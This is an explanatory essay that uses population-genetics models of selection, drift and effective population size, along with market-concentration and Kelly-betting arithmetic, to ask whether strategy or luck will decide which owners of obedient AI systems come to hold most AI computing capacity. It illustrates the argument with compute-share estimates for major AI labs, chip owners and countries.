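# Selection and chance among a few long-lived owners of AI capacity

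## Selection, drift and the question about AI owners

Population genetics studies how the mix of inherited types in a population changes from one generation to the next. Under natural selection, types that survive and reproduce better than others gain share. Shares also change by chance, which is called genetic drift, because some individuals happen to leave many offspring and others none. This luck mostly averages out in a population of millions, but in a population of five a slightly better type can easily disappear while a slightly worse one takes over. The mathematics is about a century old, and most of it also applies to competitors that are not living things.

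It might apply to competing owners of advanced AI. Suppose that AI systems faithfully do what their owners want, and that a handful of firms, states or very rich people own most of them. A *principal* is a person, firm or state whose goals a set of AI systems serves, and its *AI capacity* is the computing power, models and AI-run capital it can direct. Principals could last for decades or much longer, because firms and states have no natural lifespan, and an obedient AI workforce could keep following a founder's instructions after the founder's death if the heirs and the law allowed it. Over that time, principals' shares of AI capacity will change. One might reinvest nearly all of its income while another spends half, and a third might bet on the wrong chip design or lose a war.

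Some principals will come out of this with much more than they started with. They might owe it to what they wanted and how they went about getting it, or they might owe it to luck and a good starting position. The answer matters for anyone who cares which goals end up in control of most AI capacity. If lasting differences in strategy decide the outcome, then the goals that go with fast growth and survival will tend to win, whoever holds what today. If chance decides it, the far future depends on the first allocation and a run of accidents. (The assumption of obedience sets aside the separate worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit to institutions that AI systems run.)

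Geneticists developed the theory for genes, and few writers have applied it to the owners of AI. Applying it to owners is an inference that holds better in some places than in others.

### What selection would require

*Evolution as Explanation* (Kim, 2022), a paper on why neuroscientists lean too heavily on natural selection, gives the standard requirements for selection. Members of a population must differ in fitness, meaning their ability to survive and reproduce, and some of those differences must be heritable. For principals, these requirements amount to three conditions.

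Selection can favor some principals over others only if their strategies differ. If every principal reinvests the same fraction of its income, buys the same hardware and runs the same risks, differences in their ultimate goals have no effect on selection. For example, one principal may want to endow a church for a thousand years and another may want to settle other planets, but competition favors neither as long as both save every spare dollar in the meantime.

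The difference must also have a lasting effect on growth or survival. A principal that gains share because a rival's data centre burned down has been lucky, but one that gains share because it always builds its data centres away from flood plains may have a recurring advantage.

The strategy also has to persist, either in the principal or in its successors. Genes largely ensure this for organisms, but the heirs to a family fortune may choose to spend it on luxuries instead. Obedient AI systems might make persistence easier, because a principal could instruct them to keep to a policy and they would not tire of it.

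Where all three conditions hold, there can be *selection*, which is change in principals' shares caused by lasting differences in how well their strategies make them grow or survive. *Drift* is change in shares caused by chance rather than by any lasting difference in strategy. *Fixation* is the point at which one type has replaced all others. The *founder effect* is the lasting influence of who was present at the start, and with what share. Biologists use this term when, for example, a few birds colonise an island and their descendants carry whatever gene variants those birds had.

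Drift and selection can look exactly alike in a single run of history. Under either, one principal's share rises while the others' shares fall, and the winner's success can be credited to its strategy even if it won by chance. Telling the two apart takes many repetitions, or an independent estimate of how large the advantage was and how much luck it had to overcome. The simplest model that contains both forces gives a way to compare them.

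### The Moran process

The Australian statistician Patrick Moran published the model in 1958. *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (2024) describes it as a fundamental process for understanding drift in finite, well-mixed populations with overlapping generations. The population always has N members, each belonging to one of two types. At each step, one member reproduces and its copy replaces a random member. No types enter from outside or arise by mutation, so a type that dies out cannot return. Eventually, one type makes up the whole population.

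Selection affects which member reproduces. One type has a relative fitness of r and the other a fitness of 1, so r = 1.01 means an advantage of 1%. Geneticists call this advantage the selection coefficient, s, where r = 1 + s. When i of the N members belong to the first type, the chance that one of them reproduces is ir/(ir + N − i), as *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) sets out. The chance that the dying member belongs to the other type is (N − i)/N. The product of these two chances is the probability that the first type gains a place at this step. The probability that it loses a place is (N − i)/(ir + N − i) times i/N.

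Dividing the second product by the first leaves 1/r, so the odds of a loss against a gain are the same whether the type has one member or makes up nearly the whole population. The count behaves like the money of a gambler who repeats a slightly favourable game until he has lost everything or won all the house's money.

The rest is short. Write x(i) for the chance that the type eventually takes over when it has i members. It follows from the constant odds that each increase, from x(i) to x(i + 1), is 1/r times the increase before it. The increases therefore form a geometric series, and they must add up to 1, because x(0) = 0 and x(N) = 1. Summing the first i of them gives

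x(i) = (1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N).

*Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process* (Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues, 2011) gives the fixation probability for a single starting member as (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N).

If the members are principals and one has a strategy that the others lack, the table gives the chance that this strategy spreads to all of them. A step occurs when a principal collapses and an offshoot of another principal, with the same strategy as its parent, takes its place.

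| Number of principals (N) | No advantage | 1% advantage | 10% advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

A 1% advantage multiplies a strategy's chance of taking over by about a hundred among 10,000 competitors, but adds less than half a percentage point among five. Much larger advantages matter in a small group, but a strategy held by one of five principals still has only a 38% chance of taking over with an advantage of 50%, and needs an advantage of about 93% for an even chance.

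The bottom row could mislead, because a strategy with a 1% advantage still fails there 99 times in 100. It starts with a single member out of 10,000, so it is very exposed to bad luck in the first few steps. A fairer comparison keeps the starting share at 20%. If a type with a 1% advantage starts with 2,000 members out of 10,000, its chance of failing to take over is about two in a billion. If it starts with one member out of five, its chance of taking over is 20.4%. The two cases differ only in the number of independent competitors.

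If a principal directs a million AI systems that all follow one plan, they count as one independent competitor for this purpose, because a mistake in the plan affects all of them at once.

Other models give slightly different numbers. *On the Rate of Molecular Evolution* (Kimura and Ohta, 1971), following earlier work by J. B. S. Haldane and Ronald Fisher, puts the chance that a new mutant with a 1% advantage spreads through a large population at about 2%. Moran's model gives half that chance because it includes more luck in reproduction, with the number of offspring per lifetime varying about twice as much. This difference does not affect the argument about owners.

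### With no advantage, the chance equals the starting share

When r = 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, but the same reasoning still works. Each increase in x(i) now equals the one before, so the N increases are each 1/N, and x(i) = i/N. A type that starts with two of five places has a 40% chance of taking over.

Díaz and colleagues prove the result for one starting member by giving every member its own colour. One colour will eventually take over. In a well-mixed population with equal fitness, every colour has the same chance of doing so, 1/N, so anyone who holds i of the colours has a chance of i/N.

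A different argument carries over more easily to owners. If nobody has an advantage, the expected change in each principal's share is zero, so a principal with 40% has an expected share of 40% at every later date. If the contest ends with one principal holding everything, that principal's final share is either 100% or nothing, which averages 40% only if the principal wins 40% of the time. This argument needs only zero expected change in shares and an eventual winner, so it holds without equal sizes, single steps or any particular rule for who replaces whom. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, reached the same answer for a gene whose advantage fluctuates from one generation to the next but averages zero.

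So under pure drift the founder effect is as strong as it could be, because each principal's chance of eventually holding all the AI capacity equals its share of the first allocation. A principal that starts with 40% is more likely to win than any smaller rival, but it still has a 60% chance of losing.

Drift also takes time. In Moran's model with five equal members and no advantage, one lineage takes over after an average of 20 steps. If, for illustration, a principal collapsed and was replaced by an offshoot of another every ten years, this would take two centuries on average. Over a few decades, it is more likely that some founding lineages would disappear and several would remain.

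### When drift outweighs selection

The threshold between pure drift and near-certain victory for the better type depends on s and N only through their product, Ns. For small s, the Moran formula is close to (1 − e^(−Nsp))/(1 − e^(−Ns)), where p is the starting share. Kimura derived the general version of this expression for genes, with 4Ns in place of Ns because his organisms carry two copies of each gene and his model of reproduction is less noisy. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses 2Ns for organisms with one copy. When Ns is small, the chance of taking over is roughly the starting share p plus a small correction for merit, (Ns/2) × p(1 − p). For five principals, a 1% advantage and a starting share of one fifth, the correction is 0.4 percentage points, which is the difference in the first row of the table.

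Real populations usually drift faster than their headcount, N, implies, so geneticists replace N with the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. In one experiment with more than 100 laboratory populations of 16 fruit flies each, the effective size was 11.5. Kimura and Ohta thought it likely that Ne in nature is often a tenth of the headcount or less. Drift dominates when the strength of selection, s, is well below the strength of drift, 1/Ne. Kimura and Ohta called mutants "almost neutral" when 4Ne × s, ignoring its sign, is far below 1. *The Case for Junk DNA*, which credits the rule to Kimura, Ohta, Jack King and Thomas Jukes, uses a looser form in which s only has to be smaller than 1/Ne. Kim expresses the same comparison as the ratio of s to 1/Ne.

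For five equal principals, 1/Ne is 20%, and even the stricter version of the threshold is about 5%. An advantage of 1% falls below both. For 10,000 competitors, 1/Ne is 0.01%, so the same advantage is a hundred times larger than 1/Ne. The threshold is gradual, however. If a strategy starts with one of 100 principals and has an advantage of exactly 1/N, its chance of spreading to all of them is 1.6%, compared with 1% for a strategy with no advantage. The advantage improves its chances, but selection does not dominate the outcome.

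The same rule applies to disadvantages, and it is central to the nearly neutral theory, which Tomoko Ohta proposed in 1973. Slightly harmful mutations disappear reliably from large populations, but in small ones they behave almost as if they were harmless, and some spread to the whole population. By the Moran formula, a type with a 1% handicap takes over 19.6% of the time if it starts as one of five, but less than once in 10^45 attempts if it starts as one of 10,000. Among a few principals, then, mildly wasteful habits and goals that slightly slow their holders' growth could survive for a very long time.

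Biologists see signs of such a limit in nature. The geneticist Michael Lynch argued that selection can lower a species' mutation rate only until further improvement is too small to overcome drift, a limit he called the drift barrier. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates are a hundred to a thousand times higher in vertebrates than in single-celled organisms, which have much larger effective populations. This is the pattern Lynch's argument predicts. The same paper questions whether the idea explains differences among mammals, where effective sizes vary less. The rule therefore seems trustworthy for comparing five owners with ten thousand, where the numbers differ by orders of magnitude, but not five with eight.

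Kimura and Ohta had evidence that drift can do more than add noise to a result determined by selection. They compared one of the two protein chains of haemoglobin in humans and carp, whose last common ancestor lived some 400 million years ago, and found differences at 68 of 140 sites. That is roughly one replacement per site every billion years, and other lines of vertebrates gave nearly the same rate. If selection had driven the replacements, the rate would depend on the product of population size, the size of the advantage and how often useful mutations arise, and that product would have had to stay constant in animals as different as carp and people. Neutral mutations would give a steady rate without this coincidence, because a larger population produces more new mutants but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over, so population size cancels out. On this account, chance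 alone had replaced a large part of the molecule.

Kimura and Ohta did not extend the claim to bodies, and thought that selection had kept the outward form of "living fossils" such as horseshoe crabs nearly constant while drift changed their proteins. Similarly, selection could shape some of an AI owner's policies while drift shapes others. A policy that risks confiscation or defeat in war may carry a disadvantage of 50% or more, which is large enough for selection to matter even among five owners, while differences in the finer points of investment policy may be too small.

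Luck can matter even in a large population, because the size of an advantage can vary. Kimura analysed a type that is better on average but does badly in some generations. It can disappear even from an unlimited population if twice its average advantage is smaller than the variance of that advantage. In his example, the average advantage is a tenth of the variance and the type starts at 1%; it takes over about 3% of the time. With a starting share of 20%, an average advantage of 1% and a standard deviation of 20%, the same formula gives about a 55% chance of taking over. This kind of luck may describe owners better than Moran's does, because a bad year for a principal affects its whole holding at once, whereas in biology accidents mostly affect each member of a type separately.

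### How owners differ from organisms

Principals grow without reproducing, whereas a member in Moran's model always has size one and succeeds only when its copies replace other members. A principal can go from 10% to 60% of all AI capacity while every rival survives and even grows richer. Strict fixation, in which one principal holds all the capacity, might never happen, although a 99% share would be equivalent for most purposes.

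The coefficient s is an advantage per generation, but a principal that lives for a century has no obvious generation. Suppose a strategy adds 1% a year to growth. If principals last 30 years on average, the advantage compounds to about 35% per lifetime, and a strategy held by one principal among five has a 33% chance of taking over. If they last 100 years, the advantage compounds to about 170% and the chance is 63%. These figures are rough, and they overstate the effect of selection because the calculation leaves out luck that also accumulates from year to year. But they show that selection isn't necessarily weak when there are few competitors, because long lives strengthen it. A comparison of selection and chance therefore has to use growth and luck per year.

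Principals also vary in size. The chance of taking over still equals the starting share, as long as expected changes in share are zero. The threshold does change, because one very large principal and four small ones are not effectively five competitors, so Ne has to come from a count that allows for unequal shares. Size may also affect growth directly. Moran's r stays the same whether a type has one place or nearly all of them, but a principal with half of the world's AI capacity may get cheaper chips and better terms from governments than one with a twentieth. Early luck would then become a lasting advantage unrelated to strategy. Under the definitions above, that is a founder effect, though from outside it would look much like selection.

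Finally, principals can change strategy, whereas animals cannot change their genes. A principal that notices a rival growing faster can copy the rival's policy, perhaps within a year. If the copying is quick, the better strategy spreads to everyone before its advantage can compound, and the shares hardly move. A principal can also copy a rival's strategy without adopting its goals. It can match the rival's savings rate, for example, but keep its own plans for the proceeds. Competition then makes the principals' conduct more alike without changing the founders' goals. Other goals may be harder to separate from conduct. A principal that wants to give most of its capacity away soon cannot copy a high savings rate without giving up that goal. Much of the debate on whether competition shapes values is about how common such goals are.

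## Counting the independent competitors

A count of AI owners has to allow for their unequal sizes. If one firm has 96% of all AI capacity and four others have 1% each, the effective number of owners is close to one. Geneticists face the same problem when a few parents produce most of the offspring. Their solution closely resembles an index economists use to measure market concentration.

### Shared parents and squared shares

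Suppose that each offspring in a population has one parent, and that parent i produces a fraction p_i of the next generation. Pick two offspring at random. The chance that parent 1 produced both is p_1 × p_1, the chance that parent 2 produced both is p_2 × p_2, and so on. Only one of these things can be true of any pair, so the chances add up, and the probability that the two offspring share a parent is

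p_1² + p_2² + … + p_N².

If all N parents contribute equally, each p_i is 1/N and the sum of p_i² is N × (1/N)², or 1/N. The effective size of an uneven population is therefore Ne = 1/(sum of p_i²), the number of equal parents that would give the same probability. For example, if one parent produces 60% of the offspring and four others produce 10% each, the sum is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. Ne is then 1/0.40 = 2.5, so this population of five parents drifts as if it had 2.5 equal ones.

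Shared parentage measures drift because siblings carry the same type. Without selection or newcomers, the chance that two random members come from different founding lines falls by a fraction 1/Ne each generation. That is 20% with five equal parents and 40% with the uneven ones.

Economists call the sum of squared market shares the *Herfindahl index* (HHI). Its inverse is the effective number of equal competitors. For AI capacity, the HHI is the chance that two randomly chosen units of computing power serve the same principal. It equals 1/Ne only if each principal supplies the next generation of capacity in proportion to its present share, apart from luck. This is a reasonable first assumption when principals reinvest at similar rates, but it doesn't specify how long a generation lasts.

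### The five largest labs

The best public figures on who uses AI computing power, or compute, come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Its estimates cover compute used for research, training and running finished models. They are given in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. The shares and squares below follow from the median estimates for the end of 2025.

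| Lab | Compute used (thousand H100e) | Share of the five | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127 | 100% | 0.222 |

The HHI is about 0.22, so the five labs amount to about 4.5 equal competitors. Their inequality raises the earlier threshold, 1/Ne, only from 20% to 22%, and a strategy with a 1% advantage per generation is still far too weak to overcome drift.

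The estimates are rough. DeepMind's 90% interval runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100e, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. If we pick the value in each lab's interval that makes the group most unequal, the effective number is about 3.6. If we pick the values that make it most equal, the number is about 4.9. The data therefore support a range of about 3.5 to 5, which is precise enough for a comparison with thousands of competitors.

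The compute outside the five labs matters more to the count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so it omits the Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs together had less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, with the rest going to smaller developers, recommender systems, image and video generation, biology and other uses. On its reference estimate of 16 million H100e in operation, the five had about 38%. If very many small users shared the remainder, the effective number for the whole world would be about 31. If only 12 million were in operation, because chips took longer to install after they were sold, the effective number would be about 17.

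These larger numbers are upper limits, since some of the other users are big too. Their relevance depends on what the small users could become. A firm that runs a recommender system on a few thousand chips is a competitor in the sense of the Moran model only if it could one day replace a leading lab, or if its goals would have influence in proportion to its chips.

Newer figures suggest little change in the count among the leaders so far. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Capacity may not track spending, but if it did, and the other three labs grew at OpenAI's pace, Anthropic would catch up with DeepMind after one year and the effective number would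 still be 4.5. After three years, Anthropic would be well ahead of everyone and the effective number would have fallen to about 4.0.

Rental deals can shift shares faster than construction does. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Moving that capacity from SpaceX to Anthropic in the table lowers the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2. Epoch AI gives a deliberately naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and grow by a third more each year than the world total. They would reach about 80% within five years. Even if they split that share evenly and the rest were scattered, the world would have at most 3.1 effective competitors, down from somewhere in the tens.

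### Owners of chips and countries

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. The owners are mostly "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had nearly 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

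Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates countries' shares of AI compute from customs records and domestic production. Of the compute installed since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The American share contributes almost the whole HHI, so errors in other countries' shares hardly affect it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Raising China's share from 10% to 15% at other countries' expense would still leave the effective number of countries below two.

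| Who counts as a principal | HHI | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five largest labs only | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| All users of compute, if the others are tiny | 0.03–0.06 | 17–31 |
| The five largest chip owners only | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| All chip owners, if the others are tiny | 0.12 | 8 |
| Countries | 0.53–0.56 | 1.8–1.9 |

Which row is right depends on who can set the AI systems' goals. When a cloud company rents chips to a lab, the company collects the rent, but the chips run the lab's instructions. The company could still refuse to renew the contract or use the chips for its own models, so its ownership may matter more over a decade than in any one month. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* credits rented compute to the cloud company. It also warns that outside investors or developers own part of some data centres, and that others serve as collateral for loans. After a default, the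 lenders might decide what goals the AI systems there are given.

The country row assumes that a government can direct all the AI capacity on its territory. Some governments could probably do so in a war, but in ordinary times the assumption is much stronger than it looks. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows this by separating where a firm has its headquarters from where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through its territory. Neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough to establish government control.

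### Who controls a lab

Even a single company such as Anthropic or Meta is made up of people who may want different things. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, describes in unusual detail how the company separates profits from control. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through another class of stock, which also has no claim on profits. The public's shares split the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, and the main business partners' shares usually carry no vote.

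According to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust elects four of the seven directors after the offering and the general vote elects three. The founders control the general vote but not the whole board. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are cast in proportion to the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

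Who controls Anthropic is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. But he expects the trust to take over once enough founders leave. The trust has no end date and its trustees choose their own successors, so it could outlast everyone who set it up.

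Anthropic counts as one competitor whether the founders, the trust or a coalition of the two directs it. But who directs it affects how long its strategy persists, and that may matter more for selection than the count does. The seven founders have human lifespans and might quarrel. A self-renewing board of trustees has no natural lifespan, but each new trustee may read the founding purpose a little differently. Such a board differs from both a gene and an ordinary heir, and there is no record yet of how faithfully one preserves goals while controlling advanced AI.

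Founders also hold much of the voting power at some of the other large firms. Mark Zuckerberg has long had a majority of the votes at Meta while owning a much smaller share of the company, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held about half of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk has a 48.4% stake in SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026), though some of those shares depend on vesting conditions. He would be close to a majority of the votes even if every share had one vote.

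Such arrangements have become common. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control might help firms grow, in which case selection could favour it, but it's at least as likely that founders of very promising firms can demand terms that others can't.

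The result changes again if shareholders count as the principals. A pension fund with stakes in Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic gains little when one of them takes business from another, so drift between the firms barely affects it. If most owners held such a mixture, there would be little competition between owners. However, these shareholders rarely set the goals of the AI systems. At Anthropic, buyers of the public shares generally cannot change the outcome of a vote.

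### Cross-holdings

Zinner puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the offering. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models, and sell AI that competes with it.

How much a stake in a rival reduces the number of competitors depends on whether it brings control. Assigning 13.4% of Anthropic's compute to Google and 14.6% to Amazon raises the effective number of competitors slightly, from 4.5 to about 4.6, because it takes compute from one large holder and adds a small new one. If Google instead controlled Anthropic, the two labs would count as one with 45% of the group's compute, and the effective number would fall to 3.1. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no general vote, so the first calculation is closer to the present situation.

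Cross-holdings also slow the random drift of wealth between firms. If Anthropic wins customers from Google by luck, Google's shareholders recover about 13% of what Anthropic's owners gain. Control still drifts as fast as it would between unconnected firms, because Google's stake brings it dividends or capital gains but no say in what Anthropic's AI systems do.

### Why the luck of large firms does not average out

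The HHI also measures how much individual competitors' luck affects the total. If each principal's capacity varies by chance with the same percentage standard deviation, and independently of the others, the total varies by that standard deviation times the square root of the HHI. If each varies by 20% a year, the total varies by 0.2% with 10,000 equal firms and by 9.4% with the five labs in the table.

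Adding many smaller firms may not average out the shocks to individual firms if the largest are big enough, as Xavier Gabaix (2011) showed in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*. Real economies have a few giant firms and many small ones, so the effect of firm-level shocks on total output fades much more slowly as the number of firms grows than it would if firms were similar in size. Gabaix estimated that shocks specific to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth.

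A long tail of small firms adds little to the effective number of competitors. Suppose there are 10,000 firms, with the second half as large as the first, the third a third as large, and so on. Their HHI is 0.017, equivalent to only about 58 equal firms, and yearly luck of 20% per firm moves the total by 2.6%, compared with 0.2% if all 10,000 were equal. Accidents at a few AI developers could therefore matter a great deal even in a world with thousands of them, so whether there are enough principals for selection to work depends on their effective number.

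Shared suppliers complicate the count because they make accidents at different labs happen together. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's ownership estimates. Google and Amazon design their own chips but still share some suppliers with the rest of the industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components explorer* treats the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the source of both the advanced silicon wafers and the advanced packaging that the leading chip designers use. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that most of the extra spending on data centre equipment goes to six companies: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

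The same suppliers are increasingly investing in the labs. Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD, Micron, Microsoft, Google and an arm of TSMC all bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Their supply and financing contracts give several of them rights that the shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw on promised funds. Zinner adds that these contracts alone do not show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company. Anthropic is also developing its own data centres, partly to depend less on the cloud companies, but these will need chips and memory from much the same manufacturers.

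Accidents that affect every lab make total capacity more variable but reduce drift in the labs' shares. Suppose, for illustration, that the luck of any two labs has a correlation of 0.5. The total then varies as much as it would with only 1.6 independent labs, so a disaster at one supplier could set back nearly all AI capacity at once. But an accident that halves every lab's capacity leaves their shares unchanged. Drift comes from differences in luck, and those differences have half the variance they would have if the labs were independent. A factory fire in Taiwan would therefore cause drift only to the extent that some principals had larger stocks of chips, better insurance or another manufacturer. If a principal had these things by policy, the resulting change in shares would be selection.

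### A brief period with few owners can outweigh a long one with many

AI capacity might spread to thousands of owners once chips become cheap. Selection might then outweigh chance, but the effects of the earlier period with few owners could persist. In biology, a population that passes through a bottleneck, a period with very few members, carries the effects for a long time afterwards.

The reason is the same shared-parent calculation, repeated. In a generation with N equal parents, two lines have a chance of 1/N of merging into one. These chances roughly add up over the generations, so the average that matters is the average of 1/N, and the long-run effective size is

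Ne = t / (1/N_1 + 1/N_2 + … + 1/N_t).

This is the harmonic mean of the t population sizes, and small values dominate it. If AI capacity has 4.5 effective owners for one generation and 1,000 for each of the next nine, the ordinary average is about 900 but the harmonic mean is about 43. The first generation contributes 96% of the total drift. A longer bottleneck brings the long-run effective size closer to the smallest population size. If the bottleneck lasted five of the ten generations, the effective size would be about 9.

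So having many owners later does not make up for starting with few, as long as the later owners descend from the early ones. A thousand heirs, subsidiaries and spin-offs of five founding principals might all pursue variations on five sets of goals. The rule fails if many of the later owners come from elsewhere. In biology, migrants from another population can quickly restore the variety that a bottleneck removed. Outsiders could similarly add variety here if a government redistributed AI capacity, or if they could buy chips with money they made in other ways. The rule also fails to the extent that principals invent new strategies, much as mutation creates new gene variants, because the formula counts only the variety that survives from the original owners.

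### Where the Herfindahl index misleads

The HHI describes shares at a single moment, whereas drift is a change in shares over time. Population genetics has two sums of squares that are easy to confuse. The sum of the parents' squared contributions gives the speed of drift, while the sum of the squared present frequencies of each type gives the chance that two members are already alike, which measures how much variety is left. Data on who holds how many chips today correspond most directly to the measure of variety. They are evidence about the speed of drift only if we assume that each principal rises or falls as a single unit.

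The assumption is plausible for an owner whose AI systems all follow one plan, but it would be wrong for a state whose capacity is spread across hundreds of independent agencies and firms. Their separate accidents would mostly cancel out, so the state's share could hold steady for decades despite a very high HHI.

Even among unified owners, the speed of drift depends on how noisy their growth is. Among five equal owners with the same strategy, if luck moves each one's capacity by 2% in a typical year, a 20% share typically changes by about a third of a percentage point. If luck moves capacity by 40%, the share changes by about seven points. Drift is 400 times as fast in the second case because it depends on the square of this volatility. Yet both cases start with the same HHI, 0.20, and the same effective number of owners, five.

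## How long a difference in growth rates takes to outweigh luck

Owners have no natural generation, so comparing selection with chance requires yearly figures. Volatility (σ), the standard deviation of a principal's yearly log growth, measures luck, and the difference between two principals' log growth rates measures selection. A log growth rate is the average yearly change in the logarithm of wealth or capacity, and it can be negative even when the average return is positive.

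### Average wealth and typical wealth

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) uses a fair coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails, an average gain of 5% per toss. If a huge crowd of gamblers stake everything on every toss, their average wealth reaches about 130 times the starting sum after 100 tosses.

But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, in either order. After 100 tosses, a gambler with 50 of each has about half a percent of the starting sum, and only about 14% of the crowd are ahead. The average is high because a few gamblers get extraordinarily many heads.

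*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) traces the gap to a difference between two limits. As more gamblers play a fixed number of rounds, their average wealth settles on the rising path, but as a single gambler plays more rounds, a shrinking fortune becomes almost certain. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann argue that someone with only one fortune should judge a gamble by its growth over time, which means averaging the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply.

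The cost of volatility follows from a short calculation. A return of x in one year changes the logarithm of wealth by ln(1 + x), which is close to x − x²/2 when x is small. The average of x is the mean return, m, and the average of x² is close to σ² as long as m is small. So

log growth rate ≈ m − σ²/2.

The coin has a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation (σ) of 45%, which gives a growth rate of about −5% a round (the exact figure is −5.3%). Investors call the σ²/2 subtracted from the mean return "volatility drag". A volatility of 30% a year lowers growth by 4.5 percentage points. A principal that earns 12% on average with a volatility of 40% grows at about 4% a year, and falls behind one that earns 8% with a volatility of 20%, which grows at about 6%.

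### The Kelly criterion

Principals can choose how much volatility to accept. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs proposed betting whatever fraction of wealth makes log growth as high as possible. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, works through a bet at even money on a coin that wins 53% of the time. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of current wealth on each toss has a growth rate per bet of

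g(f) = 0.53 ln(1 + f) + 0.47 ln(1 − f).

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, at f = 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. A gambler who always stakes 6% grows by 0.18% per bet and doubles the money in about 385 bets. Smaller stakes give slower growth. Above about 12%, the growth rate is negative and the gambler's money shrinks towards zero in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. The limit is about twice the best stake because the average return rises in proportion to f while the drag rises with f². For small stakes, the growth rate is close to 0.06f − f²/2, which peaks at f = 0.06 and returns to zero at f = 0.12.

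For bets at other odds, Ziemba and MacLean's *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* gives the best stake as the edge (the average gain per dollar staked) divided by the odds. It also states Leo Breiman's 1961 theorem that a Kelly bettor's wealth eventually exceeds that of anyone with an essentially different strategy, by a multiple that grows without limit.

However, when bets are small and numerous, Thorp's formula gives a Kelly bettor a 50% chance of falling to half of the starting wealth at some point. By the same formula, a bettor who stakes half as much reduces this chance to 12.5% and gives up only a quarter of the growth. The smaller stake might suit a principal that expects rivals to attack it when it is weak.

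### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that not everyone aims to maximise log growth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes three investors Samuelson invented to make this point. Each can split their money between cash and a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or fall to a quarter of its price. Tom values wealth by its square root, Dick by its logarithm and Harriet by minus its reciprocal, so Harriet minds losses most. Tom puts everything into the stock, Dick puts in half and Harriet two ninths. If Harriet copied Dick, she would be worse off by her own standard, even over a thousand rounds of investing.

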